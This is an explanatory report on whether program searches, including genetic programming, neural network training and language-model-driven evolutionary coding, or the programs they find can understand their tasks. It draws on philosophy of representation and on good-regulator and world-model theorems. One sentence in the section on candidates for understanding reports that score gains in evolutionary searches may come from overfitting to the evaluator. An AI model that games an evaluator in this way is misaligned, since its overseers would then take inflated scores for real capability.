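# Can a search over programs come to understand what it searches about?

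## What a search over programs is, and what in it might understand

People write most computer programs line by line, but some programs are found by a search, which generates candidate programs, scores each one on a task and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers build the search, but nobody writes the program it produces, and working out how that program does its job can take a lot of study. Koza and Poli (2005), in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, count 36 cases in which one family of such searches produced results competitive with human work, including several quantum algorithms. They judged this by tests such as whether the result would qualify for a patent. Many AI researchers also consider training a neural network to be a search of this kind, which would make most of today's AI systems products of such a search.

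In this report, a "found program" is the program or network that a search produces. The question is whether a search over programs, or a found program, can come to understand what its task is about. Engineers, cognitive scientists and philosophers have given very different answers, partly because they have different candidates in mind for what would do the understanding, and partly because they disagree about what understanding requires.

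### A search for 1, 3, 6, 10

Suppose the task is to find a program that returns 1, 3, 6 and 10 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outputs are triangular numbers, which count the dots in triangles of one, two, three and four rows. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns, defines them in its entry *Triangular numbers* both as the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + n and as n(n+1)/2.

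A search needs a language in which to write its candidates. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (Gauthier and Urban, 2022) uses a very small one to search for programs that generate the sequences in that encyclopedia. The language has fourteen symbols: the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, five operations of whole-number arithmetic, a conditional and three looping operators. Every valid expression built from these symbols is a program, and together these programs make up the space of programs. The looping operator that matters here, *loop*, takes a starting value and applies an operation to it once for each whole number from 1 up to the input. The paper's running example starts at 1 and multiplies by 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, which gives the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24.

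Suppose the search starts with that factorial program and scores each program by its total error on the four examples, so lower is better. The factorials miss the wanted numbers by 0, 1, 0 and 14, a total of 15. The search then varies the program by changing one symbol, the multiplication sign, to a plus sign. The new program starts at 1 and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. It returns 2, 4, 7 and 11, each too high by one, for a total error of 4. Selection keeps this program and drops the factorial one. Changing the starting value from 1 to 0 then gives 1, 3, 6 and 10, so the error is zero and the search stops.

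The path was short because of how the score worked. If the engineers had counted exact matches instead, the factorial program would have scored two out of four and the half-finished adding program zero, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded the half-finished program. Making the two changes in the other order would not have helped, because multiplying from a starting value of 0 always gives 0.

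The adding loop is also not the only program with a perfect score. Here are three that fit the examples equally well:

| Program | Output for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Output for 5 | Output for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table with four entries | 1, 3, 6, 10 | none | none |
| A loop that adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 15 | 5,050 |
| The formula n(n+1)/2 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 15 | 5,050 |

The table is a small lookup table, a system that stores an answer for every input and computes nothing else. Gauthier and Urban's language has no tables, but a chain of conditionals can imitate one (if the input is at most 1, return 1; otherwise, if it is at most 2, return 3; and so on). If the chain ends with a plain 10, it returns 10 for the input 5 and for every larger number. Worse candidates are easy to make up. Adding (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) to the formula changes nothing for the first four inputs, because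 one of the brackets is always zero, but gives 39 for the fifth.

So somebody has to decide which of the fitting programs to return. *DeepCoder* (2016), which describes an early system that used a neural network to help write programs, calls this problem ranking and separates it from search, which is finding a fitting program at all. It notes that a popular choice is the shortest program. In Gauthier and Urban's language the adding loop takes six symbols, the formula seven and the imitation table about thirty, so choosing the shortest would return the loop. Preferring faster programs could return the formula instead, because it needs three operations however large n is, while the loop needs one addition for every step up to n.

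There is some evidence that shortness is a good guide. Gauthier and Urban checked 12,639 of their found programs against a hundred further terms of their sequences, and more than 92% gave the right numbers. In a follow-up, *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) kept both the shortest and the fastest program for each sequence, and the shortest ones generalised better. Mathematicians thought these sequences worth recording, though, and such sequences favour short programs. Even then, shortness can mislead when a sequence has very few recorded terms. For one beginning 1, 3, 7, 61, the search returned a program that fits all the recorded terms but gets later ones wrong.

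The table and the loop get the same score on the examples, so the score can't show that the loop has captured something about triangular numbers that the table has not. Showing that requires testing both programs on new inputs or examining how they work inside.

### Kinds of search

Searches differ most in the proposer, the part that suggests new candidates. The simplest proposer goes through the possibilities in order, a method called enumeration. *Narcissus* (2026) describes it as building programs from a grammar, testing each complete one on the examples and stopping when one passes. The score only determines whether the search continues. Finding a good candidate takes much more computation than checking one. The basic method in *CrossBeam* (2022) works upwards from the smallest programs, so it will eventually reach a program that fits if the language contains one, but the number of programs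 grows exponentially with their size. Fourteen symbols make about 7.5 million strings of length six and 105 million of length seven, and although most of these are not legal programs, there are soon too many for any computer to search. Engineers therefore choose a small language with only the parts that suit the problem. A review of the field, *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), calls this the most fundamental technique for making such searches feasible.

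*Genetic programming* borrows from natural selection. It starts with a population of random programs, which Koza and Poli draw as trees, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the tips. Programs with better scores (called fitness in this field) have a better chance of becoming parents. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and recombination, or crossover, swaps branches between two parents. In Koza and Poli's worked example, the target is x²+x+1 and the starting population is four programs, equivalent to x+1, x²+1, 2 and x. Crossover combines the x² from one parent with the x+1 from the other, and the error drops to zero after one generation. They call the example contrived, and real populations run to thousands or millions, but it shows that neither crossover nor mutation depends on what the code means.

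Andrej Karpathy (2017), in *Software 2.0*, argued that training a neural network is also a search over programs. A network is a very large formula. Engineers fix its shape in advance but leave open its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. *Gradient training* computes which small change to each weight would reduce the error (here called the loss), adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats. On Karpathy's account, the network's shape marks out a continuous region of the space of programs, and training searches that region for a program that works. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, defends a stronger hypothesis, that training tends to find simple procedures built from small parts. One of Furman's cases repeats the contrast between table and loop. A small network learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. It soon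 got all its training examples right but did no better than chance on the rest, presumably because it had stored something like a table. After much longer training it got the rest right too, at about the time that a compact trigonometric method took shape in its weights. Furman admits that networks whose methods can be read off so cleanly are very rare.

The newest kind of search uses a language model as the proposer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as a task with an automatic evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that rewrite code, and a procedure that picks which old programs go into the next request. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with classical genetic programming, whose operators change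 code without knowledge of what it computes. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human code when the search begins.

It is unclear whether the evolutionary part always helps. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 40 programming-contest problems, allowing each the same amount of text for a language model to read and write. One method repeatedly revised a single program using its test results, starting each new attempt afresh from the problem statement. It scored 158 points higher than the paper's version of ShinkaEvolve, a search that keeps an archive.

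### What the engineers supply

Each of these kinds of search needs something to start from. Koza and Poli say the user of genetic programming must specify the variables and constants, the operations, the fitness measure, settings such as the population size, and a rule for when to stop and which program to return. In Karpathy's account of neural networks, people supply the data and the network's shape. Peng and colleagues' system needs a description of the problem in ordinary language, a first program and an evaluator. These are mostly the same things under different names: building blocks, a score, examples or some other test for the score to use, and a stopping rule.

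The building blocks can rule out success before the search begins. Without division, remainders, conditionals and loops, Gauthier and Urban's language would have only whole numbers, the input variable, addition, subtraction and multiplication. In any program made from these, raising the input by 2 changes the output by an even number. But the output has to be 1 for input 1 and 6 for input 3, a change of 5, so no program in the reduced language fits even the four examples.

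### Three candidates for what understands

The most obvious candidate for what might understand is the program the search finds. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, describe an evolved program as a model of some behaviour, and add that mutation and recombination happen outside the model. The adding loop still works after the search ends, and it contains no trace of the factorials it came from.

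One might instead attribute understanding to the search process, together with whatever it has learned about searching. In basic genetic programming that is little, because the procedure is the same for every problem and a run's gains are stored in its population. Other search procedures do change. Gauthier and Urban's search began by combining symbols at random and solved 993 sequences. They then trained a network on those solutions to choose the next symbol, and after one more round the total was 9,431. Abramsky and colleagues discuss searches in which the mutation operators themselves evolve. When a language model proposes the programs, much of the learning took place before the search. Pelleriti and colleagues warn that a better score may come from ideas the model already had, from retuning an old program or from overfitting to the evaluator. In the 121 runs they recorded, about 30% of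 the lines of code that the searches added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, which would be surprising if the searches learned much from their own past.

The third candidate is the whole arrangement, including the engineers. Gauthier and colleagues grant that human bias remains in self-improving systems because people coded the search and learning modules. In the triangular-number example, the loop operator counts upwards and passes each count to the operation inside it, so whoever designed it had already supplied a good part of the idea of a running sum. If only the whole arrangement understands, the people in it may be doing all of the understanding.

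We can't infer whether one candidate understands from whether another does. For example, most people think natural selection understands nothing, even though it produced animals that understand things.

### Is there a model, and is a model enough?

We can ask of each candidate whether it has an internal model, and whether having one amounts to understanding. These questions are easy to confuse, but many philosophers answer yes to the first and no to the second. An internal model is an organised set of internal representations from which the system can work out what would happen in the domain. An internal representation is an internal state that stands in for something in the domain, guides what the system does and can be wrong.

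Some argue that a system needs a model to succeed over a wide enough range of tasks, and theorists have proved versions of this under particular assumptions. Sceptics argue that stored responses and rules of thumb can let a system do well on many tasks, so a good score alone is weak evidence of a model. Experimenters look inside each system to see whether it has one.

Views differ on whether having a model is enough for understanding. The computer scientist Eric Baum holds that a compact program found by search understands, because so short a program could do so much only by exploiting the structure of the world. The philosopher John Searle held that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. Others say that understanding depends on how a program's internal states came to be about anything, whether through selection, learning or contact with the world. Some hold that understanding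 takes more than an accurate model, such as a grasp of why things happen.

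## When an internal state counts as a representation

In the adding loop for triangular numbers, the running total after three steps is 6, which is also the number of dots in a triangle with three rows. Does the total represent the dots, or is it only a number the program uses to compute the next one? A similar question arises for a trained network that plays chess, or a robot that finds its way around a building. In each case, an internal state matches something outside the system, and researchers have to decide whether it counts as a representation.

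Cognitive scientists posit representations because this helps them explain how a person, animal or machine manages a task (Martínez 2025, *Mental Representation*). It is much harder to say what it takes for one thing to stand in for another (Bechtel 1998, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*). Five conditions cover most of the proposals, though few philosophers insist on all five.

### Five conditions

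The weakest condition is *information*, which requires that knowing the state reduce one's uncertainty about some feature of the domain. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) uses the standard measure, I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, and a state that always differs between the two carries the whole bit. Tree rings meet this condition, because a botanist can learn something about the weather in a given year from the width of that year's ring. Hardly anyone thinks information is enough for representation, because footprints and smoke meet the condition too.

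A stronger condition, *absence*, requires that the state can stand in for something the system no longer senses. The light-sensitive chip in a camera fails this condition because, although it matches the scene point for point, the sensor input completely determines the match, as Marstaller and colleagues note, so covering the lens destroys it. Their measure, R, therefore counts only the information that internal states hold beyond what the sensors supply. Some philosophers require less. Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that for Tyler Burge, it is roughly enough if perception keeps something constant while the stimulation varies, as when a ball looks the same size as it rolls away.

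The condition of *use* is that the system's own behaviour depends on the state. Bechtel quotes a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, in which X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. A saved photograph outlasts the scene, but it fails the condition of use because it doesn't change what the camera does. Tree rings also fail, because the botanist, not the tree, uses them.

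A representation can also be wrong. If insects strip a tree of its leaves in a wet year and the ring comes out narrow, a botanist might wrongly infer a drought. The ring itself isn't wrong, because there is nothing it is supposed to match. Many philosophers say that what a state is supposed to match comes from its function. Bechtel's example is a set of cells in the frog's retina that fire when small, blob-like shapes move past. When a pellet sets them off, they are wrong if their function is to signal insects, but right if it is only to signal small moving blobs. The researchers called them bug detectors because the frog responds to their firing in ways suited to catching bugs.

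A state that is often wrong carries little information about what it represents. But Bechtel agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that a state can represent something it has never correlated with. An instrument built to detect radiation leaks might give only false alarms because no leak ever happens, and its alarms would still represent leaks. On this view, correlation is good evidence that a state is a representation, but it doesn't make the state one.

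A model also needs *structure*, which means that relations among its states mirror relations in the domain, so that someone or something can draw new conclusions from them. On a road map, the distances between dots are proportional to the distances between towns, so a driver can measure how far apart two towns are even if the map doesn't list the distance.

### Four devices

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and switches the heating off. In James Watt's governor for the steam engine, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. As the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again. The other two devices in the table are a road map and the array in which a conventional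 chess program records the position on the board.

| | Information | Absence | Use | Error | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat strip | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Governor's arms | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Road map | Yes | Yes | Only by a reader | Yes | Only for a reader |
| Chess program's array | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat illustrates the dispute about error. If someone puts a lamp next to it, the strip bends and the heating goes off in a cold room. The strip is wrong if it represents the temperature of the room, but accurate if it represents only its own temperature. As for structure, higher positions of the governor's arms correspond to higher speeds, but nothing in the governor compares one position with another or works anything out from the comparison.

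The map has ample structure, but drivers are the ones who use it, and mapmakers' conventions determine what counts as a mistake. The chess program uses its array itself, without needing a reader. Suppose the array numbers the squares from 0 to 63, row by row. Adding 9 moves a bishop one step along a diagonal, so a bishop on square 2 can reach 11, 20, 29, 38 and 47. The program can work out whether the bishop attacks a piece on 47 by checking that the squares in between are empty, and it can do this for positions that have not yet arisen. If somebody moves a piece on the real board without updating the array, the array is wrong, and the program may propose an illegal move. Programmers chose the numbering, and a sceptic can say that the array is about chess only because they intended it to be. This dispute is about where the array's content comes from, and it can arise even for a state that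 meets all five conditions.

### Relays and models

In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one inside a physical system. He calls this the job description challenge. He thinks most of his colleagues have neglected it and concentrated on a less basic question, which is what a state represents. A good answer to the challenge must not be so loose that it finds representations everywhere, or so strict that it excludes clear cases.

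Ramsey illustrates the challenge with imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. In one, the wall pushes a rod inwards when the car gets too close, which makes the steering turn the opposite way. In another, a rudder moves along a groove shaped like the track, and the front wheels take the rudder's direction. The groove can steer the car round a bend without any part of the car touching the wall, but on a different track it would steer the car into the wall. Ramsey concludes that the groove functions as a representation, while the rod is only a relay.

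Ramsey calls states like the rod *receptors*: they respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect on. According to Ward, Ramsey thinks nobody would say the immune system's job is to represent infections, even though it responds reliably to them. By this standard, the thermostat's strip is a receptor and the chess array is a representation. Ramsey applies the same distinction to whole theories of the mind. Classical theories, which describe thinking as operations on symbols, posit genuine representations because the symbols are parts of models, but theories built on neural networks mostly do not. When Ramsey asked network researchers in the 1980s how the internal nodes were supposed to function as representations, they often shrugged and asked "what else could they be doing?" Ramsey also objects to the idea that a network's weights represent what it knows. He thinks this mistakes a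 disposition to produce certain outputs for a representation.

If Ramsey is right, researchers can't establish that a trained network has representations just by finding nodes that respond to the right things. But Ramsey was judging the explanations theorists gave in 2007, and his argument doesn't rule out that training could produce something like the groove. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has.

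Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, argues that receptors can be representations rather than mere relays, but only in systems that we construe as organisms. This would include the frog's cells but exclude the thermostat. The status of a found program would also depend on whether we regard it as something like an organism, which is an odd criterion if the aim is to explain how the program works.

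Ward extends the challenge to states that direct behaviour instead of describing the world. In Ward's view, a nerve cell that makes one muscle contract is only a trigger. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads a monkey to grasp something is different, because it can bring about the grasp through many movements, depending on where the hand starts and what the object is like. Citing the goal explains why such varied movements end the same way. To test whether a search has produced a program with something like a goal inside it, one can therefore change the circumstances and see whether the same internal state still leads to the same outcome by another route.

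### Structure that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts more internal states as representations than Ramsey does. On Shea's account, either a correlation or a structural correspondence can give a state content, so long as the system exploits it to produce some outcome robustly and a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised that outcome.

The requirement that the system exploit the correspondence matters because an ingenious enough analyst can find a correspondence almost anywhere. Suppose each of fifty pebbles on a beach is paired with one of the fifty American states. By listing pairs of pebbles, we can define a relation that holds exactly when the paired states share a border, but nobody would call the beach a map of America. Shea's leading example of a real case is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain with cells that fire when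 the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so activity can run along a route before the rat takes it, and the rat can use this to choose a path. The relation among the cells thus affects what the rat does. An analyst who finds a correspondence in a program produced by a search therefore has to show that the program relies on it.

### Does the content belong to the system?

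In a reply to critics, Shea describes the philosopher Frances Egan as objecting that the account relies on an unacknowledged pragmatic element and gives content no role in explaining behaviour. In Egan's view, the computation itself explains the behaviour, and content is a gloss that theorists add to make the computation easier to follow.

The adding loop fits Egan's view well. The triangular numbers that count dots also count handshakes. If four people all shake hands with one another, there are 6 handshakes. We can say the running total represents dots or handshakes, depending on our interests, and the program runs in exactly the same way. The rat is a harder case for Egan. Shea argues in the book that a purely neural description would leave out why a pattern of activity leads to behaviour that suits the animal's surroundings. A complete list of which cells fired would not by itself explain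 why the rat reached the food. The loop has no surroundings to succeed or fail in, and this difference suggests that Egan's view is more plausible for some programs than for others.

Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. We often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. The patterns that make these predictions work are real, but we have to take the stance to see them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues develop this idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) for devices such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer chooses to treat that range as the goal, and another observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same device. They say the choice is not arbitrary, because the device's dynamics determine which interpretations are allowed.

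The stance adds little for a thermostat, whose behaviour is just as easy to predict from the bending strip. But someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will move its queen out of danger, and will usually be right. Someone who followed only the electronics could predict every step and still miss what thousands of such moves have in common. However, behaviour is what justifies the stance, and a program could behave this way without containing any separate state for the queen. So a program can pass Dennett's test when Ramsey and Shea would still want to examine its internal states.

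### The case for doing without

Some researchers have argued that intelligent behaviour needs few representations or none, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Brooks built robots out of layers that connected sensing directly to action. One layer might keep a robot from bumping into things while another made it wander, with no central map. When the robot needed to know where a wall was, it could sense it. Marstaller and colleagues wrote in 2012 that this approach had achieved insect-level intelligence but had stalled because it suited only tasks that require no memory or outside knowledge.

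An animal's body can also reduce its need for internal representations. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, describes how female crickets find males by their song. The shape of a female's body lets through only the relevant sound, so she doesn't need an internal template to pick the song out of a noisy night. A robot built on the same principle can find its way to the song too.

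In 1995, Timothy van Gelder argued that Watt's steam governor controls an engine's speed without using representations. An engineer today might do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Watt's device has no such separate steps. Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and Bechtel replied to each.

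Van Gelder objected that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks it doesn't matter whether they use the word. The speed of a flywheel can't open a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle registers the speed in a form the valve linkage can use, and Bechtel thinks any good explanation has to mention this. Van Gelder also objected that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says the arm angle represents the speed because the valve also uses it.

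Van Gelder's next point was that the arms don't even correlate properly with the speed. The mathematics shows what he meant. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the engine speed, the arms obey

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where n is the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r friction, and the dashes stand for rates of change. When the arms are out and holding steady, θ′ and θ″ are zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Each steady speed then has its own angle. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 54 degrees when it makes 55. But while the speed is changing, the equation gives only the acceleration of the arms, and their angle lags behind. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late and partly wrong.

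Van Gelder's last reason, which he considered the deepest, was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, and that "standing for" is too simple a notion to describe this. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also affecting it.

Bechtel's replies work if use and the possibility of error are enough to make a state a representation. They don't show that the governor's arms do more than one of Ramsey's relays does, and they don't answer van Gelder's best point, his proposal that we call something a representation only if doing so helps us explain more than we could before. Once an engineer has the equations for the governor, it is hard to see what is left to explain. However, in an introduction written with Robert Port, van Gelder allowed that dynamical systems could contain representations.

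### Tasks that seem to need representations

The governor can work without representations partly because the engine is always there, turning the spindle. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, argued that Brooks's robots and the governor share this advantage, so we can learn little about harder problems from their success. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or something abstract. The system gets no usable signal from an absent thing, and the signals it gets from an abstract one have no simple physical feature in common. Facchin gives the example of things that belong to the pope. A ring and a robe look nothing alike, and neither has a visible feature that would let a simple detector identify it as the pope's.

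Clark and Toribio's own example concerns macaques, which tend to avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, because the female may help her groomer. The macaques keep avoiding these monkeys long after the grooming has stopped. The obvious explanation is that they remember the grooming and represent the social ranks. Clark and Toribio said that opponents of representation had yet to supply another explanation, though they did not claim to have proved that none is possible.

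Facchin replies that the surroundings usually do supply the missing information. A visitor who lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 km from Milan, can reach a cathedral she has never seen by following signs, asking people and counting metro stops. She needs no inner map of the city. That seems right, but signs and metro maps are themselves representations, and Facchin declines to explain how the visitor reads them. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin argue instead that whether thinking about absent things requires representations depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition do, so the representation-hungry cases can't settle the argument.

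Experimenters can test part of this directly, at least in programs found by search. They control the program's input, so they can leave out the signs and see whether it still performs well. If it does, it must have stored something from earlier input, though that might be very little. A macaque could avoid the right opponents by remembering only which monkeys it has seen grooming, without representing the hierarchy. Testing for more than that would require seeing whether it can work out something new, such as whom to avoid after two high-ranking females have changed places.

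## Whether success at a task requires an internal model

A test like the one for the macaques gives evidence about one kind of system. Several theorists have tried to prove more generally that any system that does a certain kind of task well enough must have an internal model, whatever process produced it. If they are right, engineers who run a search over programs would not need to look for models, because any program that scored high enough on a suitable task would have a model of the domain. Whether the theorems support this depends on the task, and even more on how each theorem defines a model.

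### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known early attempt to answer this question. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or, in one of the paper's examples, an airport control tower. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The best regulators minimize this entropy.

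Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or warm, and a heater has the settings high, low and off. The room ends up at 20 °C if the heater is on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and off in warm weather. Any other combination leaves it too hot or too cold. A regulator that always picks the right setting keeps the room at 20 °C, which reduces the entropy of the room's temperature to zero.

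The proof starts from a regulator that sometimes responds to the same weather in two ways, with different results for the room. Such a regulator can't be one of the best, because it could favour whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall, making the outcomes less varied and lowering the entropy. So if one of the best regulators varies its response to the same weather, the variation makes no difference to the room, as when it switches at random between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state of the system gets exactly one response, so the response is a function of the state, R = h(S). This is all they mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

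They drew broad conclusions from this result, including that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. But their proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and they acknowledge that others can do just as well without being models. Virgo and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth with pointing out in blog posts that the theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title.

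The definition of a model is a bigger problem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator whose output never changed could also count. If a room is so well insulated that the low setting keeps it at 20 °C in any weather, a heater stuck on low is a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, raises the same objection to a related result in control theory. For Thobani, a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

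Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the whole state of the system, so it has nothing to infer. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) drops this assumption. The regulator might observe only the first five digits of a ten-digit string, for example, and chance can affect both the system and the outcome. Harwood proves that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. If frost on the window and a low reading on an outdoor thermometer are equally good evidence of cold, the regulator responds to both in the same way. The proof relies on the fact that mixing two different distributions of outcomes gives a higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so a regulator can't gain by randomising between responses that lead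 to different distributions.

A regulator of this kind behaves exactly like one that calculates how likely each state of the system is and then acts on those probabilities alone. This result is more interesting than the original, because calculating probabilities from evidence is part of what people normally mean by modelling. But Harwood stresses that the theorem is about behaviour. It leaves open whether the regulator actually calculates any probabilities.

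### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple devices that perform their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would cover these devices too, so they changed the definition of a model. On their definition, a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

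The observer first chooses which combinations of system and environment count as success. The system is a good regulator if these include at least one set of combinations that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this a regulating set. Suppose a thermostat has two states, heating and off, and the room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. At the end of each minute, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches to off at 24 °C or above, switches to heating at 20 °C or below, and otherwise stays as it is. If the heating is on and the room is at 20 °C, the temperature climbs to 24, falls back to 20 and climbs again. The heating state occurs only with temperatures from 20 to 23 and the off state only with temperatures from 21 to 24. These eight combinations form a regulating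 set for an observer who wants the room between 19 and 25 °C.

The observer can now use this set to assign a belief to each internal state. If R is the regulating set, the belief for internal state x is ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}, the set of all environment states paired with x. The thermostat in its heating state "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 °C. These beliefs also change sensibly. A person who believed this and heated the room for a minute would expect 21 to 24 °C, and on reading 24 would conclude that it was 24. At the same reading, the thermostat switches to off, and its belief becomes 21 to 24 °C. This is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget details.

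They prove that any good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs that update consistently and according to which it is always succeeding. The proof is short because the system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs read off from that set never exclude the true state of the environment.

But these beliefs depend heavily on the observer. Even observers who agree on the goal can attribute different beliefs to the thermostat, because it also has a larger regulating set, in which the heating state is paired with 19 to 24 °C and the off state with 20 to 25 °C. The observer also supplies the model that the beliefs are about, which in the theorem is the real environment. The theorem therefore applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so has one belief that never changes, however complicated the house is. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation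 trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They suggest that the difference lies in how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this. Without one, nobody can use the theorem to tell which of the programs found by a search have models, because every program that succeeds at regulation has one in this sense.

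### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. With good estimates of all of them, one can simulate the environment and plan in it. They prove that such estimates can be worked out from the policy (the rule that determines an agent's next action from its history and goal) of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

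Two numbers describe how good the agent is. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Such an agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem then guarantees that the estimate P̂ satisfies

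|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. Suppose a robot is next to a door that sticks, and a push opens it with probability P. We give the robot this goal: either press the red button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 tries, or press the green button and then have it open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the likelier result. That is almost certainly green when k is 0 and must be red when k is 50. As k rises, the robot switches from green to red at some point, and for the best possible robot that point is the median number of openings. If P is 0.5, the switch comes at k = 25, and dividing 25 by the 50 tries gives 0.5, the value of P.

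The failure rate determines how far the switch can stray. At k = 24, green succeeds about 56% of the time and red about 44%. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to press green, because 44 is less than nine-tenths of 56. A robot with δ = 0.25 could press red and stay within its limit, so its switch would give a less precise estimate of P.

Each of the 50 tries takes two sub-goals, one to return to the door and push it, and another to get the required result. The first button press adds one more, so the depth is 101. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, this maximum falls to about 0.0075, so reducing it tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as deep. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

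Richens and colleagues emphasise that depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at depth 10,001 its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.022. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the possible error for an event with probability 0.001 is almost five times that probability, so the agent might not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

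The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent always sees the current state and never acts at random. The proof needs competence only at a small set of either-or goals, but few real agents would meet even that standard. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities, with an average error of about 0.03 for the agents with the most training data. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, not that agents trained without an explicit model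 acquire one.

### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

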